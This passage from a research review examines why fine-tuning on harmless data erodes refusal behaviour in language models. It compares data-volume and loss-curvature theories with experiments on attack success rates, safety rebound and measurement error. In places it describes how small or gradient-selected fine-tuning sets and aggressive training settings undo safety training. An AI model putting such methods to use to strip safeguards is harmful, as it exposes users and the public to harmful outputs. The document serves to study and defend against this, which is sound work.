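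These results fit a model that packs many rare features into one layer, but they don't prove it, because the researchers chose the size of the autoencoder, and about 65 percent of the features in the largest one never became active in a sample of 10 million tokens. Shi and colleagues also cite work in which autoencoders whose directions had barely moved from their random starting points scored almost as well on several tests as fully trained ones. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of neural networks, still lists superposition as a hypothesis. Even if superposition is real, the details of the toy networks may not apply to larger models. *Toy Models of Superposition* describes its results on geometry and on the course of training as "much more uncertain" than superposition itself.

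### What this would mean for safety features

No toy study has tested safety features, so any prediction about them is an extrapolation. A feature that triggers refusal is rarely active, and most models learn it late. If it is also weak and shares its direction with many other features, it is the kind that Wasilewski and colleagues' networks forgot fastest, which would give the capacity-pressure hypothesis a plausible mechanism.

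It is still unclear whether refusal is weak. The features that recognize a dangerous request may be strong, since they are mostly learned in pretraining and have other uses. Only the link from recognition to refusal is learned later. Later studies tie refusal to a few internal directions, but this doesn't show whether the link is strong. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep-learning theory, suggests that safety-critical features may need cleaner directions than rare features usually get. Training allocates space according to the loss, so a feature's importance to safety does not by itself give it a cleaner direction.

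The toy results also predict that forgetting depends on a feature's strength, overlap and age, whatever the feature is about. A harmless habit, such as ending each answer with a short summary, should fade at about the same rate as refusal if the model learned it just as late and as weakly. If refusal fades much faster, crowding alone can't be the reason. More safety training before release should protect refusals in a model of the same size, as long as it strengthens the features behind them.

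Researchers could test this by measuring how strong refusal and some comparable habits are, and how much each overlaps with other features, before fine-tuning a model on harmless data. Strength is easier to estimate. Calculating overlap exactly would require knowing every other feature in the layer, and Templeton and colleagues describe even their set of millions as incomplete.

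## Two mathematical accounts of why later training damages safety first

Crowded features may be one reason a model forgets refusals, but two groups of researchers have developed mathematical accounts that don't assume crowding or a shortage of storage. In *Language Models Resist Alignment*, Jiaming Ji and colleagues at Peking University attribute the forgetting to the small size of safety datasets. Springer and colleagues at Princeton attribute it to the shape of the loss function around the trained weights.

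### The data-volume account

Ji and colleagues treat training as compression. A model that predicts text well can encode it in fewer bits, because likely tokens can have short codes. A token with a probability of 1/2 needs 1 bit, and one with a probability of 1/1,024 needs 10. The training loss is the average length of these codes, so a better fit to a dataset means fewer bits per token.

They describe a dataset as a tree in which each path from the root is a possible answer with its own probability. A model learns the tree only down to a certain depth, and a larger model reaches deeper. When a model trains on several datasets together, it learns one tree whose probabilities are averages across the datasets, weighted by dataset size.

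Their theorem involves three datasets. One is very large, such as the pretraining text. Another is much smaller, such as the alignment data, meaning examples of how the model should behave, including refusals. The last is a disturbance, such as a customer's fine-tuning data, and is smaller still. As the disturbance grows, the model's fit to the other two datasets changes in inverse proportion to their sizes:

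(change for alignment data) / (change for pretraining data) ≈ constant × (size of pretraining data) / (size of alignment data)

Suppose a model was trained on 10 trillion tokens of pretraining text and 100 million tokens of alignment data, a ratio of 100,000. If a disturbance raises the loss on the pretraining text by 0.00001 bits per token, no benchmark would detect it. With a constant of 1, the same disturbance raises the loss on the alignment data by 1 bit per token, which halves the typical probability of each token. A particular five-token opening to a refusal would become 32 times less likely.

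Ji and colleagues compare this to two springs joined end to end. Pulling on the pair applies the same force to both springs, but the soft one stretches much further than the stiff one. Dataset size corresponds to stiffness. They call the tendency to return to pretrained behavior "elasticity".

The ratio depends on the sizes of the datasets, not the size of the model. A larger model learns a deeper tree, but the theorem still implies 100,000 times as much degradation on the alignment data, up to the constant.

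### Weak points in the theorem

The theorem describes a model that trains on all three datasets at once. In the example, alignment data would make up only 0.001 percent of that mixture, so the model would barely fit them to begin with. Like Gu and colleagues' knapsack theory, the theorem leaves out the order of training, in which alignment comes late and the model trains for a while on alignment data alone.

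Ji and colleagues also assume that the probabilities in all three datasets follow the same Pareto distribution, in which a few branches of the tree have much more probability than the rest. They call this the main limitation of the theory. Safety data may well violate the assumption, because many refusals are nearly identical. They also treat the datasets as independent in the theorem, although refusals depend on ordinary knowledge.

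The direction of the change is less certain than the ratio. Ji and colleagues define a normalized rate as a constant minus the number of bits needed, so a higher rate should mean a better fit, but they interpret it as a worse one. Under the printed definition, the theorem implies that the disturbance improves the fit to both datasets, so the claim that it does harm depends on their experiments.

### Resistance and rebound

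To test whether models resist alignment, Ji and colleagues fine-tuned the pretrained models Llama2-7B, Llama2-13B and Llama3-8B. They divided each fine-tuning dataset into three equal parts and saved a snapshot after each part. Every snapshot then answered a set of new prompts. Finally, they trained earlier snapshots on the answers of later ones (forward) and later snapshots on the answers of earlier ones (backward).

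Training backward, toward an earlier snapshot, gave a lower loss than training forward in all 27 comparisons. Between the first and third snapshots of Llama2-7B, the loss on general instructions was 0.167 backward and 0.235 forward. The gap was much smaller on safety data (0.285 and 0.288), but in Llama3-8B it was larger for safety than for general instructions. So these models did not consistently resist safety training more than other fine-tuning. The two directions also trained on different answers, so the backward loss may be lower partly because the earlier snapshots generated more predictable text.

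In the rebound experiments, Ji and colleagues trained Gemma-2B and Llama2-7B on 1,000 to 10,000 safe answers, then on 100 to 2,000 unsafe ones. Models trained on more safe answers started safer, but their safety scores fell faster and ended lower. Scores dropped steeply at first, then leveled off.

This result fits the picture of a stretched spring, but fits the theorem less well. The theorem predicts that with ten times as many safe examples, the model's fit to them changes only a tenth as much, so the models with the most safety training should have best resisted later training. The theorem concerns fit measured in bits, while the experiment measured safety scores, but the experiment gives no sign that more safety data protects a model.

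### Larger models rebound faster

Ji and colleagues repeated the rebound experiment on Qwen models with 0.5, 4 and 7 billion parameters. The larger the model, the faster its safety score fell at first and the more slowly it fell later. They found the same pattern when they trained models to write positive film reviews and then negative ones, and when they used a form of preference training for the second stage.

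If models lost safety because they lacked capacity, the 7-billion-parameter model should have kept it longest, but it did not. This is the paper's clearest evidence against the capacity-pressure hypothesis. However, the published Qwen models may differ in more than size. Larger models also tend to learn more from each example, so they may have learned the unsafe behavior sooner. Because the second stage used unsafe answers, we can infer little from the result about fine-tuning on harmless data. The theorem does not explain the result, because its ratio does not include model size.

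Ji and colleagues compared versions of TinyLlama, a small model, saved at different points in pretraining, and the later versions also rebounded faster. Both the data-volume account and the capacity-pressure hypothesis predict this, so the result doesn't favor either.

### Does behavior return to where it started?

Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, found the same quick rebound in newer models, including Llama-3.1-8B. They also ran the experiment in reverse, first training models to give harmful advice and then training them on good advice. These models returned to normal after only a few steps, so recently learned behavior was easy to undo whether it was safe or not.

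To test what the models retained, they trained Gemma-2-2B on safe answers and then on unsafe ones until its safety rate was back at the starting level. The safe answers were still more probable than in the original model, so the model had not fully returned to its earlier state. The typical probability of each token in those answers was about 25 percent in the original model. After the unsafe training, it was 32 percent in models with a short first stage of safety training and 35 percent in models with a stage eight times as long. Models with a longer first stage also relearned safe behavior faster.

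Here the safety behavior disappeared, but some of what the model had learned from safety training stayed in the weights. If new learning had displaced the safety training for lack of capacity, little of it should have remained.

Huang and colleagues also varied the safety data while keeping the prompts the same. One dataset used a single fixed refusal for every prompt, another chose among ten refusals, a third used varied answers written by a language model, and a fourth rewrote those answers in ten styles. Models trained on the more repetitive data started at the same level of safety but lost it faster, even when the later training used only harmless instructions. The datasets had the same number of examples, so that can't explain the difference. But the fixed refusals were probably much shorter, which would leave those datasets with fewer tokens.

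A separate question is whether harmless fine-tuning moves a model back toward its pretrained state. In *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two models on 3,000 harmless examples, chosen from the same collection in one of three ways: those with the largest gradients (the ones that called for the largest changes to the weights), those with middling gradients, or a random sample.

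For Qwen-2.5-7B, fine-tuning on large-gradient examples raised the attack success rate from 2.1 to 18.4 percent, while fine-tuning on examples with middling gradients raised it only to 5.8 percent. The model trained on large-gradient examples also ended closest to the pretrained model in its output probabilities and furthest from the aligned one. Llama-3.1-8B showed the same order. These results support the idea that fine-tuning pulls a model back toward its pretrained behavior, but Bach and colleagues compare only the fine-tuned versions with one another. Without the same measurements for the model before fine-tuning, readers can't tell how far any version moved back.

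### Why random changes should be harmless

Springer and colleagues ask why fine-tuning on mathematics would damage safety. If safety depends on only a few of the directions in which the weights could change, this fine-tuning should almost never move the weights in those directions, because mathematics has no obvious connection to them.

To quantify this, they consider a random step in a model with n parameters and d directions that matter for safety. On average, a fraction d/n of the step's squared length falls in those directions. In three dimensions, for example, a random arrow has on average one third of its squared length along any given axis. In a model with 8 billion parameters and 1,000 sensitive directions, the fraction is one eight-millionth.

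Under this baseline, larger models should be safer if the number of sensitive directions stays the same, because a random step is then less likely to hit them. That would look like evidence for the capacity-pressure hypothesis, but the calculation does not depend on how much of the model's capacity is in use.

Real fine-tuning does far more harm than the baseline predicts. Springer and colleagues cite earlier work in which fine-tuning on about 100 harmless examples was enough to weaken refusals. They conclude that fine-tuning steps are not random and that the loss landscape bends training toward the sensitive directions.

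### How a path can bend toward danger

The account measures safety by the average log-probability of the ideal answers. Near the trained weights, moving a distance s in some direction lowers that average by about ½λs², where λ is the curvature in that direction. A step in a direction with curvature 100 lowers it 100 times as much as an equal step in a direction with curvature 1.

Springer and colleagues then state three conditions, which together they call the alignment instability condition:

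1. Almost all of the curvature for safety lies in a few directions.
2. At the start, fine-tuning barely pushes the weights in those directions.
3. As the weights move, the push turns toward those directions. A number γ measures how strongly it does so.

An invented model with two weights shows how this works. The weight x matters for mathematics, and the weight y matters for safety. Both start at zero, which is the best value of y for safety. The fine-tuning loss is −x + xy. At the start, the loss falls only when x rises, so training leaves y alone. But once x is above zero, lowering y also reduces the loss, so training begins to push y down.

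After a short time t, x is about t and y is about −t²/2. A ball thrown horizontally moves the same way, straight ahead at first while gravity steadily increases its downward speed. If the curvature for safety is 100, the damage is ½ × 100 × (t²/2)², or 12.5t⁴. Doubling t from 0.1 to 0.2 therefore increases the damage 16 times, from 0.00125 to 0.02.

Springer and colleagues prove a general version of this result. Under their three conditions, the weights' drift into the sensitive directions grows with the square of training time. Damage grows with the square of the drift, so early damage grows at least as fast as the fourth power of training time. At the fourth-power rate, doubling the training time multiplies the damage by 16.

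In the two-weight model, training changed y because that lowered the loss a little faster. It could have kept y at zero and still reduced the loss by raising x, so a shortage of capacity did not contribute to the change.

### How far the proof reaches

The proof assumes the model starts by matching the ideal safe answers exactly. No real model does, but Springer and colleagues show that a weaker assumption about the shape of the loss near the starting point is enough.

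The restriction to early training is more serious. The result relies on an approximation that holds only near the starting weights, and the proof doesn't specify how many steps it remains valid for. The proof also guarantees nothing at the very start of training. If the initial push into the sensitive directions has size ε, the guaranteed drift becomes positive only after t passes about 2ε/γ. The bound on damage also has an error term that can grow as t³, which is larger than t⁴ when t is very small. The fourth-power law therefore requires a range in which t is neither too small nor too large, and the proof doesn't establish that such a range exists for every model.

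The fourth-power law is also only a lower bound. When fine-tuning moves parameters directly along the sensitive directions from the start, damage grows with the square of time, which is faster in the earliest steps. Springer and colleagues treat this as a separate and simpler case. It may better explain some of the failures they cite, such as a sharp drop in refusals within five training steps, because a fourth-power curve is very flat at first.

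The paper calls the loss of safety "structurally inevitable", but that is true only if all three conditions hold. It does not measure how strongly the push turns toward the sensitive directions, because doing so takes too much computation for a large model.

### The curvature experiments

Springer and colleagues tested the first condition by estimating the curvature around safe answers in Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.2-3B. Computing it for all the weights at once would be impractical, so they analyzed each weight matrix separately and compressed its gradients to 4,096 numbers. In every matrix, a few directions had much higher curvature than the rest.

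The estimate used only 100 safe answers, with one gradient per answer, so at most 100 of the 4,096 directions can show any curvature. Some of the concentration therefore comes from the method. The paper also did not make the same estimate for mathematics or general knowledge. It notes that neural networks typically have a few steep directions and many flat ones, so finding this pattern for safety does not show that safety is unusually fragile.

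They then fine-tuned both models on seven datasets and had another language model rate the answers to 520 harmful requests from 1 (harmless) to 5 (most harmful). Four of the datasets are enough to show the range when training changed all the weights:

| Fine-tuning data | Qwen3-1.7B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.24 | 1.11 |
| 100 mathematics problems | 3.42 | 1.38 |
| 100 random instructions | 2.92 | 1.76 |
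| 100 selected instructions | 3.68 | 3.70 |
| 100 harmful answers | 3.98 | 4.51 |

The selected instructions came from the same harmless collection as the random ones, but earlier researchers had used gradients to pick ones likely to damage safety.

Qwen was the smaller model and lost more safety when fine-tuned on mathematics, as the capacity-pressure hypothesis predicts. But the two models come from different families, and Qwen was fine-tuned at twice the learning rate, so this is not a fair comparison of sizes. Springer and colleagues also report no capability scores for the fine-tuned models, so the experiment can't show whether safety fell before capability.

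To link the harm to curvature, the paper computes an overlap score by multiplying each model's change in weights by the curvature for safety. When training changed all the weights, the score generally separated harmful datasets and bad advice from harmless data. It did not separate the selected instructions from harmless data, even though they did almost as much harm as bad medical advice. It also failed to predict harm when training used LoRA. The score measures only how far the weights ended up in steep directions, and no experiment in the paper tracked damage over time to test the fourth-power law.

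### Is either account about safety in particular?

Neither proof involves refusal or harm. In the data-volume account, anything a model learns from a small dataset is fragile, and Ji and colleagues saw the same rebound with the tone of film reviews. In the curvature account, a "skill" is any set of ideal answers, so the conditions could apply equally to French or long division.

Safety can be lost first only if it differs from capabilities in some measurable way. In the data-volume account, the difference is the number of examples, which developers already know. The curvature account holds only if safety is steeper than capabilities, or if fine-tuning turns more strongly toward safety. Researchers can check this by measuring the sharpness of safety and capability tasks in the same model.

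Both accounts can therefore explain uneven losses in a model with room to spare, but they make different predictions.

The two accounts differ in how they treat the content of the fine-tuning data. The data-volume theorem accounts for the size of a disturbance but not for which examples it contains. In the curvature account, the examples matter because they determine where the weights move. The selected instructions did much more harm than the same number of random ones, which favors an explanation based on gradients, although the overlap score failed to predict the greater harm.

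Another test is to vary how much safety data a model sees or when it sees it. The data-volume theorem predicts that ten times as much alignment data would cut the damage to a tenth, regardless of training order. In the curvature account, extra data would help only by flattening the steep directions or weakening the turn toward them. The few results so far do not settle this, though *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports that models that had learned good behavior during pretraining did not revert under later harmless training.

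The accounts also differ on whether a damaged model returns toward an earlier state. Elasticity should make it more like the pretrained model, as Bach and colleagues found in their comparison. Curvature gives reason to expect the model to move away from safe answers, but not to return to any earlier state.

Researchers could also test whether damage grows with the fourth power of time by measuring it at every step of harmless fine-tuning. They would need to use the log-probability of safe answers, because refusal rates can be misleading. Huang and colleagues show that how fast safe behavior changes depends on p(1 − p), where p is the probability of a safe answer. This is about 0.01 when p is 99 percent and 0.25 when p is 50 percent. The refusal rate can therefore hold steady and then collapse even if the pressure from training stays constant.

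Comparing models of different widths would help test whether crowding contributes to the curvature effect. If safety and mathematics share directions, as features do in the toy networks, learning mathematics could steer updates more strongly into the directions that safety depends on. A wider model might then have a smaller γ and lose safety more slowly. If γ stayed the same as models grew wider, the extra width would not protect against this kind of damage.

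## Experiments that train safety and capability one after the other

Both mathematical accounts are attempts to explain an observation from 2023. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues fine-tuned chat models that refused harmful requests. About 100 harmful examples were enough to undo much of the safety training. Refusals weakened even after fine-tuning on Alpaca, a popular collection of ordinary instructions and answers.

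### How well the finding has held up

Later studies confirm that this can happen, but the amount of damage they report varies widely. In *Benign Samples Matter! Fine-tuning On Outlier Benign Samples Severely Breaks Safety*, Guan, Hu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat and had GPT-4 rate its answers to 330 harmful requests from 1 (safe) to 5 (most harmful). The average rose from 1.18 to 1.38 after training on all of Alpaca, and to 1.61 after training on Dolly, a similar dataset. Training on 100 random examples from either dataset made no clear difference. In *Safety Offset Learning*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) found even less damage from a cleaned version of Alpaca. After training, three newer models scored between 1.00 and 1.13 on one set of harmful requests, close to a perfect record of refusal.

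At the opposite extreme, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) report in *When Safety Routing Breaks* that fine-tuning all the weights of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 100 random Alpaca examples raised the attack success rate (ASR) from 6.2 to 75.4 percent. When they used LoRA with the same model and amount of data, the ASR was 2.4 percent. So fine-tuning on harmless data can greatly weaken a model's refusals or leave them intact, depending on the training method.

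### Comparing both orders

All these experiments put safety first and something else second. They can't show whether a capability in the same position would have suffered as much. Ung and colleagues therefore trained in both orders. They started from the pretrained Llama-2 7B instead of its chat version, because refusals would have complicated the tests, and chose six tasks:

- The capability tasks were ARC (grade-school science questions with four options), CommonsenseQA (five options) and CommonsenseQA 2.0 (yes or no).
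- The safety tasks were ToxiGen (labeling a statement about a demographic group as toxic or not), BBQ (questions designed to expose social bias) and SaFeRDialogues (replying gracefully, in free text, after someone objects to an offensive remark).

Every task had 2,261 examples, and each stage of training lasted 100 steps of 16 examples. For each of the nine pairs, Ung and colleagues measured how many points of accuracy the model lost on the task it had learned first. A negative number means the model improved on that task.

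| Capability task | Safety task | Capability lost when first | Safety lost when first |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC | ToxiGen | 0.1 | 6.9 |
| ARC | BBQ | 1.0 | 43.5 |
| ARC | SaFeRDialogues | 0.4 | 3.2 |
| CommonsenseQA | ToxiGen | −0.1 | 4.0 |
| CommonsenseQA | BBQ | 16.9 | 46.9 |
| CommonsenseQA | SaFeRDialogues | 0.0 | 0.8 |
| CommonsenseQA 2.0 | ToxiGen | 9.3 | 38.1 |
| CommonsenseQA 2.0 | BBQ | 7.4 | 13.5 |
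| CommonsenseQA 2.0 | SaFeRDialogues | −1.0 | 4.4 |

Safety lost more in all nine pairs, an average of 17.9 points compared with 3.8. The pattern also held at other learning rates, which set how far each training step moves the weights.

A shortage of storage can't explain this asymmetry. The correct answers to 2,261 five-option questions contain about 5,250 bits, less than a millionth of what a 7-billion-parameter model can store. Both training orders also used the same model and number of examples, so any pressure on capacity should have been about the same.

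The asymmetry is less clear-cut than the averages suggest. The model scored 61 percent on CommonsenseQA 2.0, where guessing would earn 50, so it had only 11 points to lose. It lost 9 of them after training on ToxiGen. In the reverse order, ToxiGen lost 38 of its 41 points above chance. These losses, 84 and 92 percent, are nearly equal. When CommonsenseQA 2.0 is paired with BBQ, the ranking reverses. CommonsenseQA 2.0 lost two thirds of its margin above chance, while BBQ lost less than a third, even if we assume that guessing would get half the BBQ questions right. In other pairs, such as ARC and BBQ, the gap is so wide that adjusting for chance doesn't matter.

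The format of the answers probably mattered as well. Performance on ToxiGen fell most after training on CommonsenseQA 2.0, the other task with two possible answers, and performance on BBQ fell most after training on the two multiple-choice tasks. The new training may have overwritten the model's way of answering more than its knowledge about toxicity or bias.

SaFeRDialogues is the only safety task in which the model writes freely, as a chat assistant does, and scores on it fell by 0.8 to 4.4 points. The true loss could be larger, because a classifier scored the replies for toxicity, and a model that had started answering "The correct answer is B" would probably pass. This task doesn't test refusal either, so the experiment is better evidence about chained fine-tuning in general than about refusals.

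The drop in accuracy also varied between demographic groups. When training on CommonsenseQA 2.0 followed training on ToxiGen, accuracy on the worst-affected group fell about 10 points more than the average. Accuracy fell most on statements about Muslims after all three capability tasks. The fine-tuning data had the same number of examples for each group, so a shortage of examples at that stage can't explain the differences, though a shortage in pretraining could.

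### Were the safety tasks sharper?

Ung and colleagues checked whether the loss has higher curvature for safety than for capability, which Springer and colleagues did not. Both groups used the same rule, in which damage grows with curvature and with the square of the distance the weights move. For a given distance, the largest curvature in any direction therefore sets an upper bound on how much a second task can harm the first.

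After the first stage of training, they estimated this curvature from 50 examples per task. ToxiGen and BBQ had much sharper minima than the three capability tasks. Across the six tasks, a linear fit between curvature and average forgetting had an R² of 0.85.

A line fitted to six points is weak evidence, especially when two of them lie far from the rest. But SaFeRDialogues had low curvature and lost little even though it is a safety task, so forgetting went with high curvature rather than with safety as such. This supports an explanation based on the loss landscape over one based on capacity, unless crowding caused the high curvature in the two outlying tasks.

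### Which harmless data do damage

If new training displaced safety behaviors because the model lacked capacity for both, the amount of new data should matter more than its content. Several studies have held the amount constant and varied the content.

In *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning*, Hsiung, Pang and colleagues (2025) varied how closely the safety data resembled the later fine-tuning data. They started with a pretrained Llama-2-7B and trained it on general conversations mixed with 1,000 or 5,000 refusals and other safe answers. They chose either the answers whose internal representations in the model were most similar to those of the later task, the least similar answers, or a random set. Then they fine-tuned the model on Alpaca or a collection of chat summaries.

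Models whose safety data resembled the later training data gave harmful answers slightly more often. With 5,000 safety examples, 44.7 percent of answers were harmful in the high-similarity group after training on Alpaca, compared with 39.7 percent in the low-similarity group. The gap ranged from 3 to 7 points across the four comparisons. The paper's headline figure of 10.33 points matches a run in which Hsiung and colleagues also mixed safety examples into the later training. In one comparison, the random safety set led to worse results than the similar one, which the theory does not predict.

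The same results are in some tension with the data-volume theorem. After training on Alpaca, models with 1,000 random safety examples went from 21.7 to 56.3 percent harmful answers, and those with 5,000 went from 6.7 to 41.3 percent. Five times as much safety data made the models safer to begin with, but harmful answers still rose by the same amount, about 35 points. This doesn't refute the theorem, which concerns fit in bits, but the damage did not shrink fivefold as one might have hoped.

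Other studies changed the fine-tuning examples. Guan and colleagues found that a small set of harmless but statistically unusual examples damaged safety far more than a random set of the same size. Wang and colleagues found that the most damaging harmless examples were those that trained a model to answer questions it had at first been inclined to refuse. A plausible explanation is that such examples teach the model to stop refusing, even when it should refuse.

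One popular explanation is that harmless examples damage safety when their gradients resemble those of harmful ones. Guo and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning on the 100 Alpaca examples whose gradients least resembled those of harmful examples. The attack success rate still reached 52.7 percent, compared with 76.2 percent for a random set. They call these rates comparable and conclude that gradient conflict is not the primary cause. The 23.5-point difference is substantial, though, and a fairer reading is that gradient conflict makes the damage worse but isn't necessary for it.

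### Reasoning data and shared neurons

Training a model to reason better about mathematics can make it more likely to help with harmful requests. Yan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Backfires*, fine-tuned eight models on three sets of mathematics problems. The share of harmful answers rose by an average of about 1 percentage point for the two easier sets and about 5 points for GSM8K, whose word problems take several steps to solve. After GSM8K, the rise was 14 points in one model and close to zero in four others.

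To check whether the wording of the problems caused the rise in harmful answers, they built a second version of the data that kept the same text but only required the model to copy earlier information. Fine-tuning on this version lowered the share of harmful answers by 0.05 points, while fine-tuning on the version that required reasoning raised it by 5.27 points.

The style of reasoning mattered more than the presence of mathematics. Yan and colleagues noticed that models tended to take certain shortcuts, such as looking for confirmation of a first answer without checking it. They had a language model rewrite the solutions in two ways, one full of these shortcuts and one without them. All eight models became more harmful after training on the version with shortcuts, while five became less harmful after training on the version without them. Both versions taught the same mathematics and were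 about the same length, so the amount of new material can't explain the difference.

To find the neurons involved in refusal, they then rephrased harmful requests to make refusal more certain and picked out the neurons whose activity rose most. Switching these neurons off raised the share of harmful answers by 13.3 points, while switching off random neurons lowered it by 2.2. It also lowered mathematics accuracy by 18.2 points, compared with 7.3 for random neurons. So the neurons that support refusal also seem to contribute a good deal to mathematics.

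Yan and colleagues tracked the overlap during training with a score that combined how much these neurons' activity fell on harmful requests and how much it rose on mathematics. In Qwen3-4B, the score had a correlation of 0.89 with the loss of safety across eight checkpoints. The correlation averaged 0.65 over four models but was only 0.30 in one model. For randomly chosen neurons, the average was 0.06.

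This is evidence that safety shares weights with the skills that the new training revises. Neurons might serve both purposes because the model has too few of them, or because refusal and mathematics both depend on reading a request carefully. Six of the eight models provide limited evidence about which explanation is right. They form three pairs, each from a single family, in which the larger model is a mixture of experts, a design that adds parameters but uses only some of them for each token. After training on GSM8K, the larger Qwen and Phi models lost much less safety than the smaller ones, as the capacity-pressure hypothesis predicts, but the larger Mistral model lost more. The designs differ in too many ways for these pairs to show which explanation is correct.

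### Refusals that are overridden but not erased

Guo and colleagues propose that fine-tuning leaves a model able to recognize harmful requests but disrupts the link between recognizing and refusing them. They estimated curvature layer by layer before and after fine-tuning on 100 Alpaca examples. Curvature on the output side of the last layer rose 11.2-fold for refusals, compared with 1.2-fold for science questions in a model they had trained on those instead.

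They also translated the model's internal state at each layer into the words it made most likely. In the damaged model, the signal for refusal words still grew through the later layers, much as before, but the signal for compliance words grew earlier and higher, exceeding the refusal signal.

Another of their tests is only weak evidence for their conclusion that the last layer is the main cause. They copied the internal state after the last layer from the undamaged model into the damaged one, which recovered 96.9 percent of the difference in the refusal signal. But the state at that point almost completely determines the next word, so copying it would restore the refusal wherever in the network the damage had occurred.

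Refusals are easy to restore, which is the best evidence that the knowledge behind them survives. After training on 100 Alpaca examples damaged the refusals, training on 10 safety examples brought the attack success rate (ASR) down to zero. In one version of the model, starting each answer with an apology cut the ASR from 59.6 to 2.1 percent without changing the weights, but in another the ASR fell only from 85.7 to 34.9 percent. Ung and colleagues restored most of the lost accuracy with 5 percent of the original safety data.

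Ten examples can't teach a model what is dangerous about thousands of different requests, so they could not have restored that knowledge if new learning had pushed it out. These results are therefore evidence against a shortage of storage, and they are consistent with Huang, Chen and Dong's finding that safety training leaves traces after the behavior has gone. The ten examples might also have taught the model to refuse too much, which exam scores would not measure.

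### How much depends on the training settings

In the strongest challenge to this line of research, *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* (November 2026), Joshi, Srebro and Malach argue that much of the forgetting in published experiments comes from the choice of learning rate and batch size (the number of examples per step). Researchers usually choose these settings for the best score on the new task and never check what else the model has lost.

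One study repeated a published experiment in which Llama-3.1-8B learned to answer questions from MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. With the original settings, the model's average score on five earlier abilities, including refusal and resistance to jailbreaks, fell by 33 points. With a fifth of the learning rate and an eighth of the batch size, the average rose by 0.6 points. The model also gained more on MMLU, 12.1 points instead of 9.3.

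This changes how to read Guo and colleagues' results, because they fine-tuned all the weights of the same model at the higher of these two learning rates. Fine-tuning on 100 examples lowered its MMLU score by 14 points, about a third of its margin above guessing. After 5,000 examples, its MMLU score was 28 percent, barely above the 25 percent expected from guessing, while the ASR stayed at about 71 percent. Safety did decline first, but capability then declined too. A practitioner who checked any capability score would have rejected this model.

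Gentler settings don't always solve the problem. When Joshi and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on questions from the American bar exam, the settings with the best balance still cost an average of 9.9 points across nine earlier abilities. Keeping the loss under 2 points meant giving up about two thirds of the gain on the new task. The bar-exam run also shows where refusals stand among other abilities:

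| Ability | Before | After bar-exam training |
|---|---|---|
| Following instructions | 73.3 | 50.4 |
| Mathematics | 72.3 | 52.9 |
| Writing code | 60.1 | 45.4 |
| Refusing harmful prompts | 77.2 | 65.2 |
| Resisting jailbreaks | 21.5 | 10.7 |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 71.8 | 71.6 |

Refusal fell by 12 points, less than instruction following, mathematics or code did. Resistance to jailbreaks fell by a similar number of points, but this was half of its low starting score. MMLU barely changed. Across all the runs, the large losses were in tasks where the model writes its own answer, while scores on tasks with fixed options fell little.

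The choice of capability test can affect whether safety appears to be lost before capability. Studies usually measure refusal from written answers and capability from multiple-choice exams. In the bar-exam run, safety would look uniquely fragile if refusal were compared only with MMLU, but fairly robust if it were compared with mathematics.

Joshi and colleagues also found that forgetting depended on training settings in a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, and they conclude that limited capacity alone does not explain forgetting. Their Llama results fit this conclusion. At the original, aggressive settings, the 8-billion-parameter model forgot more than the 1-billion-parameter model in both experiments they repeated (33 points versus 24, and 26 versus 21). At gentler settings, the smaller model forgot slightly more. The two models were trained with different learning rates, so these results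 don't isolate the effect of size, but they show that settings can matter more than size.

Joshi and colleagues also tested whether the distance the weights had moved could warn of severe forgetting, but found no noticeable difference in distance between runs with severe forgetting and runs without it. Distance is one of the two factors in Ung and colleagues' bound, so the direction of the movement presumably makes the difference. These findings do not explain why a high learning rate does so much harm, and Joshi and colleagues do not claim to know.

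### Judges that misread damaged models

Some of the reported loss of safety is probably measurement error. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four models on five harmless datasets with LoRA and tested them on 1,840 harmful requests. After training on ARC, where every correct answer is a single letter, Qwen3-4B often answered harmful requests with a single letter too. The automatic judge, Llama Guard, marked many of these answers as unsafe, and the share of the model's answers it classified as harmful rose from 27 percent before fine-tuning to 49 percent after. A single letter gives no harmful help. The model had lost the ability to hold a conversation, and Llama Guard's ratings made this look like a loss of safety.

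*When Are Sparse Feature Interventions Actually Localized?* (2026) warns that short, repetitive or garbled text can cause the same error, and recommends adding a judge that checks whether the answer carries out the harmful request. Garbled answers could also have inflated the attack success rate of Guo and colleagues' most heavily damaged models.

Even for coherent answers, the conclusion can depend on the test. When Vishnubhotla and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K, the model finished safer than it began on one set of harmful requests and less safe on another. The conclusion also depends on when safety is measured. Harmful answers generally became more common in the first two passes through the data and rarer in later ones, while accuracy on the new task kept improving. In both 8-billion-parameter models, the rate of harmful answers usually ended close to where it had started.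 A study that stops after one pass could therefore report a serious loss of safety that practitioners would not see, because they train until accuracy peaks. Limited capacity does not easily explain the recovery, since the model was still learning the new task while its safety improved.

*An Investigation of Model Coherence* (2026) found that models fine-tuned on narrow tasks often contradict themselves when asked the same question several times, which leading commercial models rarely do. A single answer from a narrowly fine-tuned model is therefore a poor guide to how it generally behaves.

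### Is it just ordinary forgetting?

Safety may erode through the same forgetting that affects a model's other abilities. Yan and colleagues describe the harm from reasoning data as an instance of catastrophic forgetting, even though they trace it to particular neurons. In Joshi and colleagues' experiments, most earlier abilities rose and fell together from one training run to the next, as they would if a single process were eroding them all. On this view, people focus on the loss of refusals because they test for refusals and because losing them is dangerous.

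Guo and colleagues disagree, and their lightly trained models do show a gap between refusals and exam scores. After training on 100 examples, Qwen2.5-7B lost about 61 percent of its safe answers and about 9 percent of its margin above guessing on MMLU. But most of what MMLU tests is learned in pretraining, and the results from the toy networks suggest that refusal should be compared with something the model learned just as late.

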